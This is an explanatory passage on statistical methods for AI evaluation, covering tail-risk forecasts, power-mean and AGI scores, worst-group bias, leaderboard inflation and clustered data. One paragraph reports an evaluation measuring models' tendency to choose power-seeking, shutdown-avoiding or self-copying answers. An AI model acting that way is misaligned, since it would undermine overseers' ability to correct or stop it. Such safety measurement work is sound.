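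The researchers tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 AI-written queries about each. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, the predicted risk of the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all the settings they tried. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since the true risk could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10% for a forecast of 1%. But the method underestimated the risk only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest.

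Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one of many queries produces harmful instructions. As with false matches in a large face database, this chance can be high even when the risk from each query is small. They didn't test whether the forecasts stay accurate when the kinds of queries change, and they warn that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) builds on similar estimates of the risk of each query. If F(τ) is the share of queries whose risk is at most τ, the chance that the worst of n new queries exceeds τ is

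1 − F(τ)ⁿ

The paper tests such forecasts on 7,725 queries, using 30% of them to predict the rest. The queries are 25 paraphrases of each of 309 questions, so they are far from independent, and the test is less varied than the total suggests.

The formula also applies to environments. If a diagnostic system fails in 5% of hospitals, a hospital that buys it has a 5% chance of being affected, but a company that sells it to 20 independently chosen hospitals has a 64% chance of at least one failure. A 95% quantile may therefore be enough for a hospital but too low for the supplier.

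One experiment by Jones and colleagues comes close to measuring a tail over environments. They generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set a model up for an application such as sales or medicine. For each one, they measured how likely the model was to choose answers that involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 on questions where no system prompt in the evaluation had made the bad answer more likely than the alternative. But the model only answered multiple-choice questions, and a single AI model wrote all the system prompts, so real applications may vary more.

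## Averages that give weak domains more influence

A tail average leaves out every result outside the worst share. A power mean keeps every environment in the score, but lets low results affect it more than high ones. With shares wᵢ, scores sᵢ and an exponent p, it is

M(p) = (w₁s₁^p + … + wₖsₖ^p)^(1/p)

When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary weighted average, or arithmetic mean. When p is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which SWE-fficiency uses. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, which for three equally weighted scores is the cube root of their product. As p falls without limit, the result approaches the worst-group score.

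With equal shares, the help desk's two models score as follows:

| | Arithmetic (p = 1) | Geometric (p = 0) | Harmonic (p = −1) | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 75.0 | 72.4 | 69.7 | 50 |
| Model 2 | 84.7 | 84.6 | 84.5 | 80 |

Model 1's harmonic mean is 5.3 points lower than its arithmetic mean because its scores are far apart. Model 2's scores are close together, so its harmonic mean is only 0.1 points lower.

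Model 2 leads in every column, so the choice of p doesn't affect the ranking here. The choice does matter with the test's shares (70%, 20% and 10%). Model 1 leads 87.5 to 86.8 on the arithmetic mean but trails 86.1 to 86.8 on the geometric mean. The ranking changes at a p of about 0.46.

### Stated weights and actual influence

One more point in environment i raises the power mean by roughly wᵢ(M/sᵢ)^(1−p) points. With equal weights, an extra point on fraud reports raises Model 1's score by 0.33 points under the arithmetic mean, 0.48 under the geometric mean and 0.65 under the harmonic mean. An extra point on billing questions raises it by 0.33, 0.25 and 0.18 points, respectively. Under the harmonic mean, fraud reports have 3.6 times as much influence as billing questions on Model 1's score, even though both have a stated weight of one third. For Model 2, the ratio is only 1.2.

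The United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income, has had this problem. In 2010 it switched from an arithmetic to a geometric mean so that it would no longer treat its components as perfect substitutes (VoxEU, *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*). Ravallion's *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012) pointed out that the switch also greatly reduced the implicit weight on longevity in poor countries relative to rich ones, and that most users would not realise this.

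*Recasting Human Development Measures* (Anand, 2018) sets the two formulas side by side. We can see how they differ by applying them to an invented country with indices of 0.5 for life expectancy, 0.4 for education and 0.1 for income. Under the earlier arithmetic mean, a small rise in the life-expectancy index adds a third of its size to the total, but under the geometric mean it adds only 18%. In a country with 0.9 on all three indices, the rise adds a third under either formula.

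### When a stricter average makes sense

*VAHBench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that make long videos, combines three aspects of quality with a geometric mean because an arithmetic mean lets strengths offset weaknesses at a constant rate, while a minimum doesn't rise when only the stronger aspects improve. Scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 have the same arithmetic mean, 0.6, as scores of 1, 0.75 and 0.05, but the geometric mean is 0.600 for the first set and 0.335 for the second.

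Averages that give weak domains more influence suit aspects of a single output, since a video with an implausible plot is bad no matter how consistent its characters are. If a task requires three abilities in turn, and failures are independent, the chance of success is the product of the three success rates. Ranking systems by that product gives the same order as ranking them by the geometric mean of the rates.

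The help desk is different because each query belongs to only one environment, so a failure on a fraud report doesn't affect an answer about billing. If the arithmetic mean is weighted by each environment's share of queries, it equals the proportion of queries that the model handles correctly. A manager could still prefer a stricter average out of concern for the worst-served customers, but that would be a value judgement.

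Stricter averages also need a meaningful zero. If the fraud reports were yes-or-no questions, Model 1's score of 50 would be no better than guessing. Rescaling that environment so that guessing scores zero would lower Model 1's arithmetic mean from 75.0 to 58.3 and its geometric mean from 72.4 to zero.

In many benchmarks, the choice of mean hardly affects the ranking. *ATLAS* (2026), which tests how well 26 models handle long texts, uses a harmonic mean of three category scores. Switching to an arithmetic or geometric mean gives almost the same ranking, with a correlation of at least 0.995, and no model moves more than three places. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which rates organisations' use of AI, suggests comparing the arithmetic and geometric results because a large disagreement shows that an organisation's good average depends on strengths that offset a real weakness.

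### An AGI score plotted against p

The most ambitious use of power means concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI). Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as AI that can match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They adapt a leading theory of human abilities, known as CHC theory, into ten domains:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
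- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Each domain counts for 10% of the total. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, or 58% in the figures later critics used.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objected that an arithmetic mean lets a system make up for a complete lack of memory with excellent mathematics. Fourati's alternative, proposed in October 2025, is to plot the power mean of the ten scores against p and report the average height of the curve from p = −1 to p = 1:

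area score = ½ ∫ M(p) dp

| | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Area score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

Both models are now old, and these figures don't show how current models would score. Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. That September, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with many proposed tests of general intelligence and noted that some of the proposed dimensions still lacked a direct evaluation. Fourati calculated an area score of 67% for the newer Gemini 3 Pro, but used 17 ordinary benchmarks, so the score isn't comparable with GPT-5's 24%.

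### One zero and an arbitrary floor

GPT-5 scored zero in one domain, storing long-term memories. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, and calculating the harmonic mean would require dividing by zero. Fourati therefore raises every score below 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶.

The result depends heavily on the value chosen for the floor. With ten equally weighted domains, each zero score multiplies the geometric mean by the tenth root of the floor. GPT-5 has one zero, so raising the floor from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻², or 1%, multiplies its geometric mean by the tenth root of 10,000, about 2.5, and lifts it from 16% to about 39%. Its area score rises from 24% to 36%. GPT-4 has four zeros, so the same change multiplies its geometric mean by about 40, from 0.2% to 9%.

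The geometric mean also depends on the units used for the scores. Fourati's formula uses a scale from 0 to 100, where a floor of 10⁻⁶ would give GPT-5 a geometric mean of about 10%. The published 16% corresponds to a scale from 0 to 1.

Fourati suggests that the floor can represent the smallest competence a test could detect. But a model would have to get about three million questions wrong in a row for an evaluator to be 95% sure that its true score was below one in a million, so a realistic floor would be much higher. Other evaluators have chosen very different floors. *The Token Efficiency Index*, for example, uses 10⁻⁹, which would reduce GPT-5's geometric mean to 8%.

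The area score is also sensitive to real improvements in a weak domain. If GPT-5 had scored 1% on storing memories instead of zero, its arithmetic mean would have risen by 0.1 points and its area score by 12 points. Fourati considers a hypothetical successor that scores 30% on storing memories and is otherwise identical. Its arithmetic mean would be 61%, 3 points higher than GPT-5's, but its area score would be about 55%, more than double GPT-5's.

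A system that scores 100% in nine domains and zero in the tenth has an arithmetic mean of 90% but an area score of 38%, so it ranks below a system that scores 40% in every domain. Someone who considers the missing ability indispensable might accept that ranking. But with a floor of 10⁻², the first system's area score is 56% and the order reverses, so the ranking would depend on a constant that Fourati introduced to keep the calculation from breaking down.

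The list of domains matters just as much. Reynolds (2025) points out in *From Checklists to Clusters* that CHC theory treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as parts of one broad ability. GPT-5 scored zero on storage and 40% on retrieval. If the evaluator merges them into one domain with a score of 20%, the zero disappears, and both the geometric mean and the area score rise to about 55%.

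Merging raises the scores, and applying the strict rule within domains lowers them. GPT-5's 70% for reasoning is an arithmetic mean of its scores on five abilities, including a zero for adapting to unstated rules. Fourati calculates that a weighted geometric mean would reduce the 70% to 19%, and concludes that even the 24% area score is optimistic. An evaluator has to decide at which level a strength may offset a weakness, because the power mean doesn't determine this.

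### The range of p

Fourati chose −1 to 1 as a moderate range. Averaging GPT-5's curve from 0 to 1 instead gives 46%, and averaging it from −2 to 1 gives 16%. Because GPT-5 has a domain score of zero, its curve stays close to zero for most negative values of p, and the negative half of Fourati's range contributes less than 1 of the 24 points. Extending the range further into negative values lowers the average mainly by dividing almost the same area by a larger width.

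The area score also reduces the curve to a single number. It gives every value of p in the range equal weight, and a reader can't recover the curve from it. Fourati agrees that no single figure captures general intelligence and recommends that developers report the arithmetic mean alongside the stricter measures. The curve is more useful than the area score, at least when no domain score is close to zero.

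On Fourati's 17 benchmarks, GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2 to 56.5) but a lower geometric mean (39.7 to 42.3) and a lower harmonic mean (10.8 to 16.8). The geometric means differ mainly because of a test of understanding computer screens, on which GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36.2%. A very hard mathematics contest contributes more than that test to the gap between the harmonic means, although GPT-5.1 scored 1.0% on it and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 1.6%. If Claude had also scored 1.0%, its harmonic mean would have fallen from 16.8 to 12.3.

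### Agreement with other benchmarks

In support of the area score, Fourati notes that GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, are closer to its area score of 24% than to its 58%. One version of GPT-5 solved about 18% of the puzzles and another about 10%. GPT-4's area score of 7% is similarly close to a result of about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

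This is weak evidence. A percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human-level ability are different quantities, so we have no reason to expect them to be equal. With enough benchmarks to choose from, some score will match almost any figure. GPT-5.1's scores on Fourati's 17 benchmarks range from 1% to 94%.

ARC-AGI-2 also tests the wrong domain for this purpose. GPT-5's area score is low because it can't store memories, and the puzzles don't test memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues place ARC-AGI-2 within reasoning, where GPT-5 scored 70%. If the poor ARC-AGI-2 result is evidence about anything in the profile, it suggests that the 70% was too high.

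The other match isn't independent, because the headline figure in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) is itself a harmonic mean across tasks, calculated after adding one percentage point to every accuracy to avoid zeros. Both averages give weak results more influence, so both tend to be low when results are uneven.

Later results don't fit the claimed agreement. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2, less than half its area score of 67%, though that score came from a different list of tests. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8% and Claude Fable 5.2 93.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. After using Fable 5.2, Mollick (2026) wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that it still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks. That is one user's judgement, but it suggests a system can nearly master the puzzles without being equally good at everything.

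### Weights based on how central an ability is

Reynolds, also writing in October 2025, kept the arithmetic mean and questioned the equal weights. On this view, an ability should count for more if it is more central to intelligence. The proposed weight for domain i is

wᵢ = λgᵢ + (1 − λ)cᵢ

gᵢ reflects how closely the ability correlates with general intelligence in people, and cᵢ is a judgement about how much other abilities depend on it. Each sums to one across the domains. Reynolds recommends varying λ from 0.6 to 0.9 and publishing the range beside the equal-weight score. A gap of more than 10 points would indicate an uneven profile in which the weights matter, and a gap of less than 5 would mean that equal weights did little harm.

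Reynolds offers one illustrative set of weights, including 14% for reasoning, 13% each for knowledge and mathematics, 7% for storing memories and 6% for speed. These raise GPT-5's score from 58% to about 65%. This is awkward because Reynolds begins by asking whether a system that can't retain anything new deserves to be called generally intelligent, but gives memory storage less weight than Hendrycks and colleagues do.

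The weights rest on limited evidence. Reynolds acknowledges that correlations between people's abilities don't show which abilities depend on which, and that AI systems may be organised differently. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly separates the origin of CHC theory, which predates the debate about AGI, from later decisions about how to weight its domains for AI. Varying λ also covers only disagreement about how to combine the two sources, not errors in the sources themselves.

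The two proposals answer different questions. Weights determine how much a domain matters, and p determines how far strength elsewhere can make up for weakness in it. An evaluator can change either without the other, as GPT-5's scores show (with Fourati's floor of 10⁻⁶):

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 58% | 16% |
| Reynolds's illustrative weights | 65% | 26% |

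Changing the weights is a poor way to express the view that an ability is indispensable. To bring GPT-5's arithmetic mean down to 24%, storing memories would need about 63% of the total weight, with the other nine domains sharing the rest equally. The score would then mostly measure memory storage, and a system that stored memories perfectly but had no other ability would get about 63%.

Lowering p has the opposite fault, because it makes a low score in any domain harder to offset. Reynolds argues that a slow system can still learn and reason, whereas one that retains nothing can't build on experience. If that is right, an evaluator should let other strengths offset low speed but not a lack of memory, and no single value of p can do both. The evaluator could instead require a minimum score for storing memories and take an ordinary average of the other domains. Readers could apply such a rule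 themselves if the evaluator published all ten scores, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend.

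## Statistical errors in worst-group scores and curves

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on 20 groups with 100 items each, and the model's true accuracy is 80% in every group. Each measured score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points. The lowest of 20 such scores is, on average, about 1.87 standard errors below the true accuracy, so the evaluator should expect a worst-group score near 72.5%. The highest score should be near 87.5%, so the results would show a gap of about 15 points between groups with the same true accuracy.

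This error is called selection bias, or the winner's curse. Each of the 20 scores is an unbiased measurement on its own, but picking the lowest introduces bias because that score is usually low partly by chance. If the evaluator tested the same group on 100 new items, the group's expected score would be 80%.

More groups make a low score by chance more likely, and smaller groups make each score noisier, so both increase the bias. If the evaluator divided the same 2,000 items into 5 groups of 400, the expected lowest score would be about 78%. With 100 groups of 20, it would be about 56%. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), on image classifiers, describes the same decline as the number of groups grows and suggests looking at several of the worst groups instead of one. In the 20-group example, the average of the lowest three scores would still be only about 74%.

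The bias is small when one group is clearly worse than the rest. At the help desk, Model 1 scores 50 on fraud reports and at least 80 on everything else. With 100 or more cases in each group, chance is very unlikely to change which group scores lowest, so 50 is a nearly unbiased estimate of the worst-group score.

In an intermediate case, where one of the 20 groups has a true accuracy of 70% and the others 80%, the weak group gets the lowest score only about 70% of the time. The rest of the time, the evaluator wrongly identifies one of the other groups as the weakest. The lowest score averages about 69%, only a point below the weak group's true accuracy. But the group that gets the lowest score has an average true accuracy of 73%, so its score is about 4 points too low on average.

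Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, draw the same distinction for companies that test several options and adopt the one with the best result. An estimate can be wrong about the chosen option or about the option that is really best, and a correction that fixes one error can worsen the other. In their simulations, the uncorrected estimate worked best when the options differed a lot, while choosing on one part of the data and measuring on another worked better when the options were similar. An evaluator correcting a worst-group score therefore has to decide whether to estimate the accuracy of the group that scored lowest or of the group that is truly worst.

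### Weak groups that the results hide

A worst-group score can also be too favourable. Suppose the model is 95% accurate for half the people in one of the 20 groups and 65% accurate for the other half. The group's accuracy is still 80%, and the expected worst-group score is still near 72.5%. That score is about 7.5 points too low for the listed groups, but it is also about 7.5 points too high for the people the model serves worst. A statistical correction for selection bias would raise the score, moving it further from the 65% accuracy those people get.

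Dropping or merging small groups often obscures how a model performs on them. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a medical test set of 5,000 patients. Of the 2,689 women in the set, 620 are over 80, and only six of those are Hispanic. Sex, age and ethnicity together define 32 groups, and nearly half have fewer than 25 patients. Merging the smallest groups into "other" produces a steadier score, but that score may not describe any of them.

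The number of groups can quickly exceed what a realistic test can cover. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) combines three yes-or-no characteristics with three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, which makes 2,592 groups. Testing each group on 100 items would require 259,200 items. Models also tend to be less reliable on small groups, as *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) points out, so measurement is often least accurate for the groups where accuracy matters most.

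### Correcting measures of disparity

Many fairness reports summarize the differences between group scores in one number. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) examined six such measures, including the gap between the highest and lowest scores, the ratio between them, and the variance. They proved that the variance, the mean absolute deviation and the largest deviation from the average all overstate the true differences on average, and found in simulations that the other three do too.

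The bias can make one characteristic look more troubling than another only because it has more categories. Suppose a model is 80% accurate for everybody, and an evaluator divides 5,000 people evenly into 15 age bands, then into 40 languages. The measured gap between the best and worst groups will average about 8 points for age and 15 points for language.

For the variance, Lum and colleagues give an exact expression:

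expected variance of measured scores = true variance between groups + average sampling variance

The correction subtracts an estimate of the sampling variance from the variance of the measured scores. In the 20-group example, the measured scores have an expected variance of 16 and the sampling variance is also 16 (4²), so the corrected variance is zero. If the measured variance were 25, the corrected variance would be 9, so the true standard deviation between groups would be about 3 points instead of 5. The subtraction sometimes gives a negative number, which Lum and colleagues replace with zero. This is sensible because a variance can't be negative, but it reintroduces a little upward bias.

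A common way to put an interval around the corrected variance is the bootstrap, in which the evaluator repeatedly draws new samples from the test results and recalculates the variance each time. The original results already contain sampling noise, and each new draw adds more, so Lum and colleagues subtract both amounts, a step they call double correction.

The variance corrections were tested on 5,000 simulated people in 100 groups. When every group had the same true accuracy, the true variance between groups was zero. None of the 95% intervals from the uncorrected or singly corrected variance contained zero, but over 99% of the doubly corrected intervals did. When true accuracy varied between equally sized groups, the intervals contained the true variance 15% of the time with no correction, 68% with one correction and 95% with two.

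The correction changed the conclusion on real data too. Lum and colleagues trained a model on 1994 US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and compared its true positive rate, the share of high earners it identified, across races and age bands. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences, but the doubly corrected ones included zero. The smallest age band had only about 15 people in the test set. The test may have been too small to detect a real difference, so this result doesn't show that the model works equally well for everyone. The corrected variance also describes only the overall spread, so it can't identify the worst group.

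### Borrowing strength across groups

To improve the estimate for each group, an evaluator can use information from similar groups. For the six Hispanic women over 80, this means also using the results for other women, other patients over 80 and other Hispanic patients. Herlihy and colleagues do this by fitting a regression to the group scores. They choose the effects θ that minimise

Σ (θ₀ + θ·φₐ − Zₐ)² / σₐ² + λ · Σ |θⱼ|

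Here Zₐ is the measured score of group a, and σₐ² is the sampling variance of that score, so groups with noisier scores count less. The vector φₐ lists the group's features, such as sex, age band and ethnicity, and includes a separate marker for that exact combination. The last term is a penalty on large effects. If λ is zero, the regression returns the raw scores. As λ grows, the estimates all move towards one common value. The method picks the λ whose estimates best predict held-out results.

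Herlihy and colleagues tested structured regression on records of diabetes patients from 130 US hospitals. They treated 73,988 admissions as the whole population, repeatedly drew samples of 5,000, and compared the estimates with the population's true figures. Structured regression was much more accurate than the raw scores, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. Two older methods that also pull noisy scores towards an average did about as well overall, but structured regression tended to be best for small groups. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

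However, a method that pulls unusual scores towards the average can hide a real failure. One of the older methods, empirical Bayes, shows how. Its estimate is

m + (Z − m) · τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where m is the average across groups, τ is the standard deviation of the groups' true scores, and σ is the standard error of this group's score. Suppose m is 80 and τ is 5, and a group scores 60. If it has 400 items and a standard error of 2, the estimate is about 63. If it has 25 items and a standard error of 8, the estimate is about 74. The second figure is a reasonable guess for a typical group with that score, but if the model really is 60% accurate for this group, most of the failure has disappeared.

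Smoothing is most likely to hide failures that occur only in a combination of characteristics. In the earlier example of a service that scores 95 or 65 depending on region and age together, each region and each age band averages 80. Data from the rest of the region or age band therefore pulls every group's estimate towards 80, and only the marker for the exact combination can capture the difference. With little data in each group, the penalty may shrink that marker's effect to almost nothing. An evaluator who uses smoothed estimates should publish the raw scores and group sizes beside them, and collect more data on any small group with an alarming raw score.

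Other ways of getting more from a small test set carry the same risk. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts survey statisticians' small-area methods to language models, combining each domain's direct estimate with information from other domains. Van Breugel and colleagues train a generative model on the test set to produce extra cases for small groups. Their estimates for minority groups were more accurate than estimates from the real test data alone. But because the generator learns from the same test set, it may not reproduce a failure that rarely appears in the real cases.

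### Bounds that hold for every group at once

A 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value. If an evaluator publishes separate 95% intervals for 20 independent groups, the chance that at least one misses is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Readers usually pay the most attention to the most extreme group, whose interval is also the most likely to miss.

Simultaneous intervals are wider than separate ones, so that all of them contain their groups' true scores with the stated probability. In the 20-group example, a separate 95% interval extends about 8 points on either side of the score. Dividing the 5% error rate equally among the groups, which is a simple adjustment, widens this to about 12 points.

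That adjustment becomes wasteful when there are thousands of overlapping groups, because it ignores how much their errors have in common. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the bootstrap to take the overlap into account:

1. Draw a new sample from the test results, with replacement, and recalculate every group's score.
2. Find the change in each group's score, scale it to allow for group size, and record the largest scaled change across all groups.
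3. Repeat this many times, and find the value t that the largest change stays below in 95% of the samples.

For groups above a chosen minimum size, the recommended version gives the lower bound

measured score − t · s / √P

where P is the group's share of the test set and s is the standard deviation of the item scores. The margin therefore doubles when the group is a quarter of the size. Below the minimum size it grows much faster, and the bound soon becomes useless.

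Because t allows for the largest error anywhere in the collection, the evaluator can choose which group to discuss after seeing the results. The collection must be limited, for example to all age ranges or all combinations of certain characteristics. For searches without such a limit, Cherian and Candès recommend splitting the data, using one part to find weak groups and the other to test them. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) instead repeats the search on many perturbed versions of the data, measures how much luck tends to inflate the selected subgroup's result, and subtracts that amount.

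The guarantee is exact only for large samples. In one of Cherian and Candès's simulations, with between 100 and 1,600 test cases, bounds designed to all hold at once 90% of the time did so in 81% to 89% of trials. The stated confidence is therefore probably somewhat too high for a small test.

Every statement should be correct when an evaluator is certifying that a system is good enough for all groups, but a few false alarms may be acceptable when the aim is to find groups to investigate. For that purpose, Cherian and Candès also offer a method that limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged groups that are flagged wrongly. They applied it to COMPAS, a program that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend, using records of 6,781 people. They looked for combinations of race, sex and age in which the false positive rate was at least 5 points above average, and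 set the false discovery rate at 10%. The method flagged nearly every group under 25. Among African-American defendants, whose higher false positive rate was already well known, it traced the problem mainly to younger people.

### Intervals for a whole curve

A worst-subpopulation curve has the same problem, since a reader may look at any point on it. The worst 10% of cases are also part of the worst 20%, so the points are not independent. This overlap reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

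Suppose the evaluator already knows the order of the cases from worst to best, every case is equally noisy, and the curve plots the average score of the worst 5% of cases, the worst 10%, and so on up to 100%. With a separate 95% interval at each of these 20 points, all 20 intervals contain their true values only about 75% of the time. For 20 independent groups, the figure would be 36%. A finer curve would do worse than 75% because it would have more intervals that could miss the true value.

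A curve therefore needs a simultaneous confidence band, and Cherian and Candès computed one for a related curve. They tested a method whose prediction ranges should contain the true value 90% of the time (90% coverage), using 4,000 cases and 1,275 intervals of the input variable. With 95% confidence, no interval of length 1 had coverage below 80.2%, and none of length 2 had coverage below 83.0%. A reader can use both bounds, and similar ones for every other length, without further correction.

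The band accounts for sampling noise around the curve, but not for error from misidentifying the tail. The debiased estimator of Li and colleagues only partly solves that problem.

### The winner's curse on a leaderboard

Selection also inflates the scores of top-ranked models. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues measured this on 14 benchmarks in *SOTA or Luck?* (2026). Their main example is a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, with 173 entries tested on 500 software tasks. Each entry combines a language model with the program that runs it as an agent.

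The method draws 268 of the 500 tasks at random, with replacement, and ranks the entries on that sample. It then measures how far the winner's score on the sample exceeds the same entry's score on all 500 tasks. The average excess over 5,000 repetitions, multiplied by √(268/500) to match the size of the full benchmark, estimates how much the first-place score is inflated. The same calculation works for every other place. The samples are smaller than the benchmark so that the noise from resampling outweighs the chance differences that already separate near-equal entries.

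Two entries tied for first with 79.2%. Subtracting the estimated inflation of 0.9 points lowers their scores to 78.3%. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

The order at the top was also uncertain. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the samples, and the third-placed entry in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues give each entry a range containing at least 80% of its ranks across the samples, and put entries in the same tier if their ranges share at least one rank. This places 13 entries in the top tier, or 29 if the ranges contain 99% of the ranks. The evidence supports a tie better than a single winner, as it did for the two versions of GPT-4 that changed places after two votes were removed.

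Xu and colleagues checked the correction by repeatedly splitting each benchmark in half. They ranked the entries and estimated the inflation on one half, then measured the winner's score on the other half. Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average size of the error from 2.38 to 0.73 points. These errors are larger than they would be on the complete benchmarks, because each half has fewer tasks.

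The improvement varied. On a test with only 50 instruction-following tasks, the winner's error fell from 7.8 to 3.2 points, which is still large. For second place on SWE-bench Verified, the correction turned an overstatement of 0.66 points into an understatement of 0.72. The correction removes most of the systematic error but leaves most of the random error. In simulations with known true scores, the winner's average inflation fell from 1.41 to 0.21 points, but the root-mean-square error fell only from 1.97 to 1.55. The correction also doesn't account for test questions that leaked into training data, or for developers who submit many versions and publish the best.

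### What carries over to worst-group rankings

The lowest-scoring group probably looks worse than it is, just as the highest-scoring one probably looks better than it is. Evaluators can adapt the idea of ranks with ranges by resampling the items within each group, ranking the groups each time, and reporting every group that often comes last. They can also use half the items to pick the worst group and the other half to score it.

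The 0.9-point figure doesn't apply to gaps between groups. All entries on SWE-bench Verified attempt the same tasks, so an easy set of tasks tends to raise all their scores together. Different groups usually contain different items, so their errors are independent and produce larger chance gaps. The proofs by Xu and colleagues also assume one shared set of tasks, so groups of different sizes need their own resampling scheme and checks.

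The bias in worst-group scores differs between models, so it can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose Model P is 80% accurate in all 20 groups of 100 items, while Model Q is 74% accurate in one group and 95% accurate in the rest. Model P's expected worst-group score is about 72.5%, because any of its groups can score lowest by chance. Model Q's is about 74%, because the same group nearly always scores lowest. Model Q will therefore tend to rank higher, although its true worst-group accuracy is 6 points lower. An evaluator has to correct each model's score separately before comparing the models.

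A comparison of two models within one group is more precise if both answer the same items. Suppose each model is 80% accurate on 100 items, and on 10 of those items one model is right and the other is wrong. The standard error of the difference between their scores is about 3.2 points, compared with 5.7 if they had answered separate sets of 100 items.

Even so, 100 items are often too few to rank many models. Neuhof and Benjamini, in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026), analysed 15 language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, with 100 questions from each, and found that the rankings differed substantially between subjects. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) reports that the test could not distinguish any of the models from the others on one subject, but separated them into several groups on macroeconomics. A table listing the "best model" for each subject would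 make both results look equally certain.

### Clustered items

The calculations so far treat every item as a separate piece of evidence. Herlihy and colleagues describe a dataset for testing speech recognition where this is badly wrong. It has 4,282 audio snippets, but only 105 people recorded them. If a system struggles with one person's voice, it will probably struggle with most of that person's snippets.

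A standard formula shows how much this matters. With m items per person and a correlation of r between results for the same person, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) · r

Here m is about 41. If r were 0.2, the factor would be about 9, and the 4,282 snippets would provide as much information as roughly 480 independent ones. The true margins of error would be about three times as wide as those calculated by treating every snippet as independent.

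Clustering affected the conclusions as well as the margins. When Herlihy and colleagues treated snippets as independent, they found strong evidence that race and sex had a combined effect on errors beyond their separate effects. When they averaged each speaker's snippets before the analysis, that evidence disappeared, although race and sex each still mattered.

The usual remedy is to resample whole clusters, such as all of one person's snippets, instead of individual items. Tasks in SWE-bench Verified form clusters because they come from 12 software projects. When Xu and colleagues accounted for this clustering, the estimated inflation barely changed, but the top tier shrank from 13 entries to 4. Ignoring clusters can therefore make a ranking look less certain as well as more certain. Twelve clusters are too few for a precise answer, and Xu and colleagues treat the result as a stress test.

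### Mislabelled groups

Evaluators often don't know which group a person belongs to and have to guess. If the guesses are wrong at random, differences in accuracy between groups look smaller than they are. Suppose a model is 90% accurate for one group and 60% accurate for another group of the same size, and an evaluator mistakenly puts a random fifth of each group's members in the other group. The measured accuracies are then 84% and 66%, so the measured gap is 18 points instead of 30.

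Guesses that are wrong in a systematic way can change the gap in either direction. Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, study US medical data in which a statistical method estimates the probability of each patient's race or ethnicity from their surname and neighbourhood. They show that the error in a group's measured performance depends on how the mistakes in these probabilities relate to the model's mistakes. For an overall error rate e and a group's measured error rate g, it is

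[(1 − g) · e · ε − g · (1 − e) · ε′] / share of the group

Here ε is the average amount by which the probabilities overstate group membership among cases the model gets wrong, and ε′ is the same average for cases it gets right.

The evaluator can't observe ε or ε′, so Wastvedt and colleagues recommend calculating the result for a plausible range of each. Suppose the overall error rate is 10%, a group with a 20% share has a measured error rate of 15%, and ε′ is zero. If ε is between −0.05 and 0.05, the group's true error rate is between about 12.9% and 17.1%. Collecting accurate information about group membership would narrow this range, but testing more patients wouldn't.

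### How many items each group needs

Each group needs more test items if the confidence intervals must hold for all groups at once. For a score near 80%, a separate 95% interval of ±4 points needs about 384 independent items. If the intervals must hold simultaneously for 20 groups, each group needs about 910 items, and for 50 groups, about 1,080. The number per group rises slowly, so most of the extra items for a longer list come from having more groups to test.

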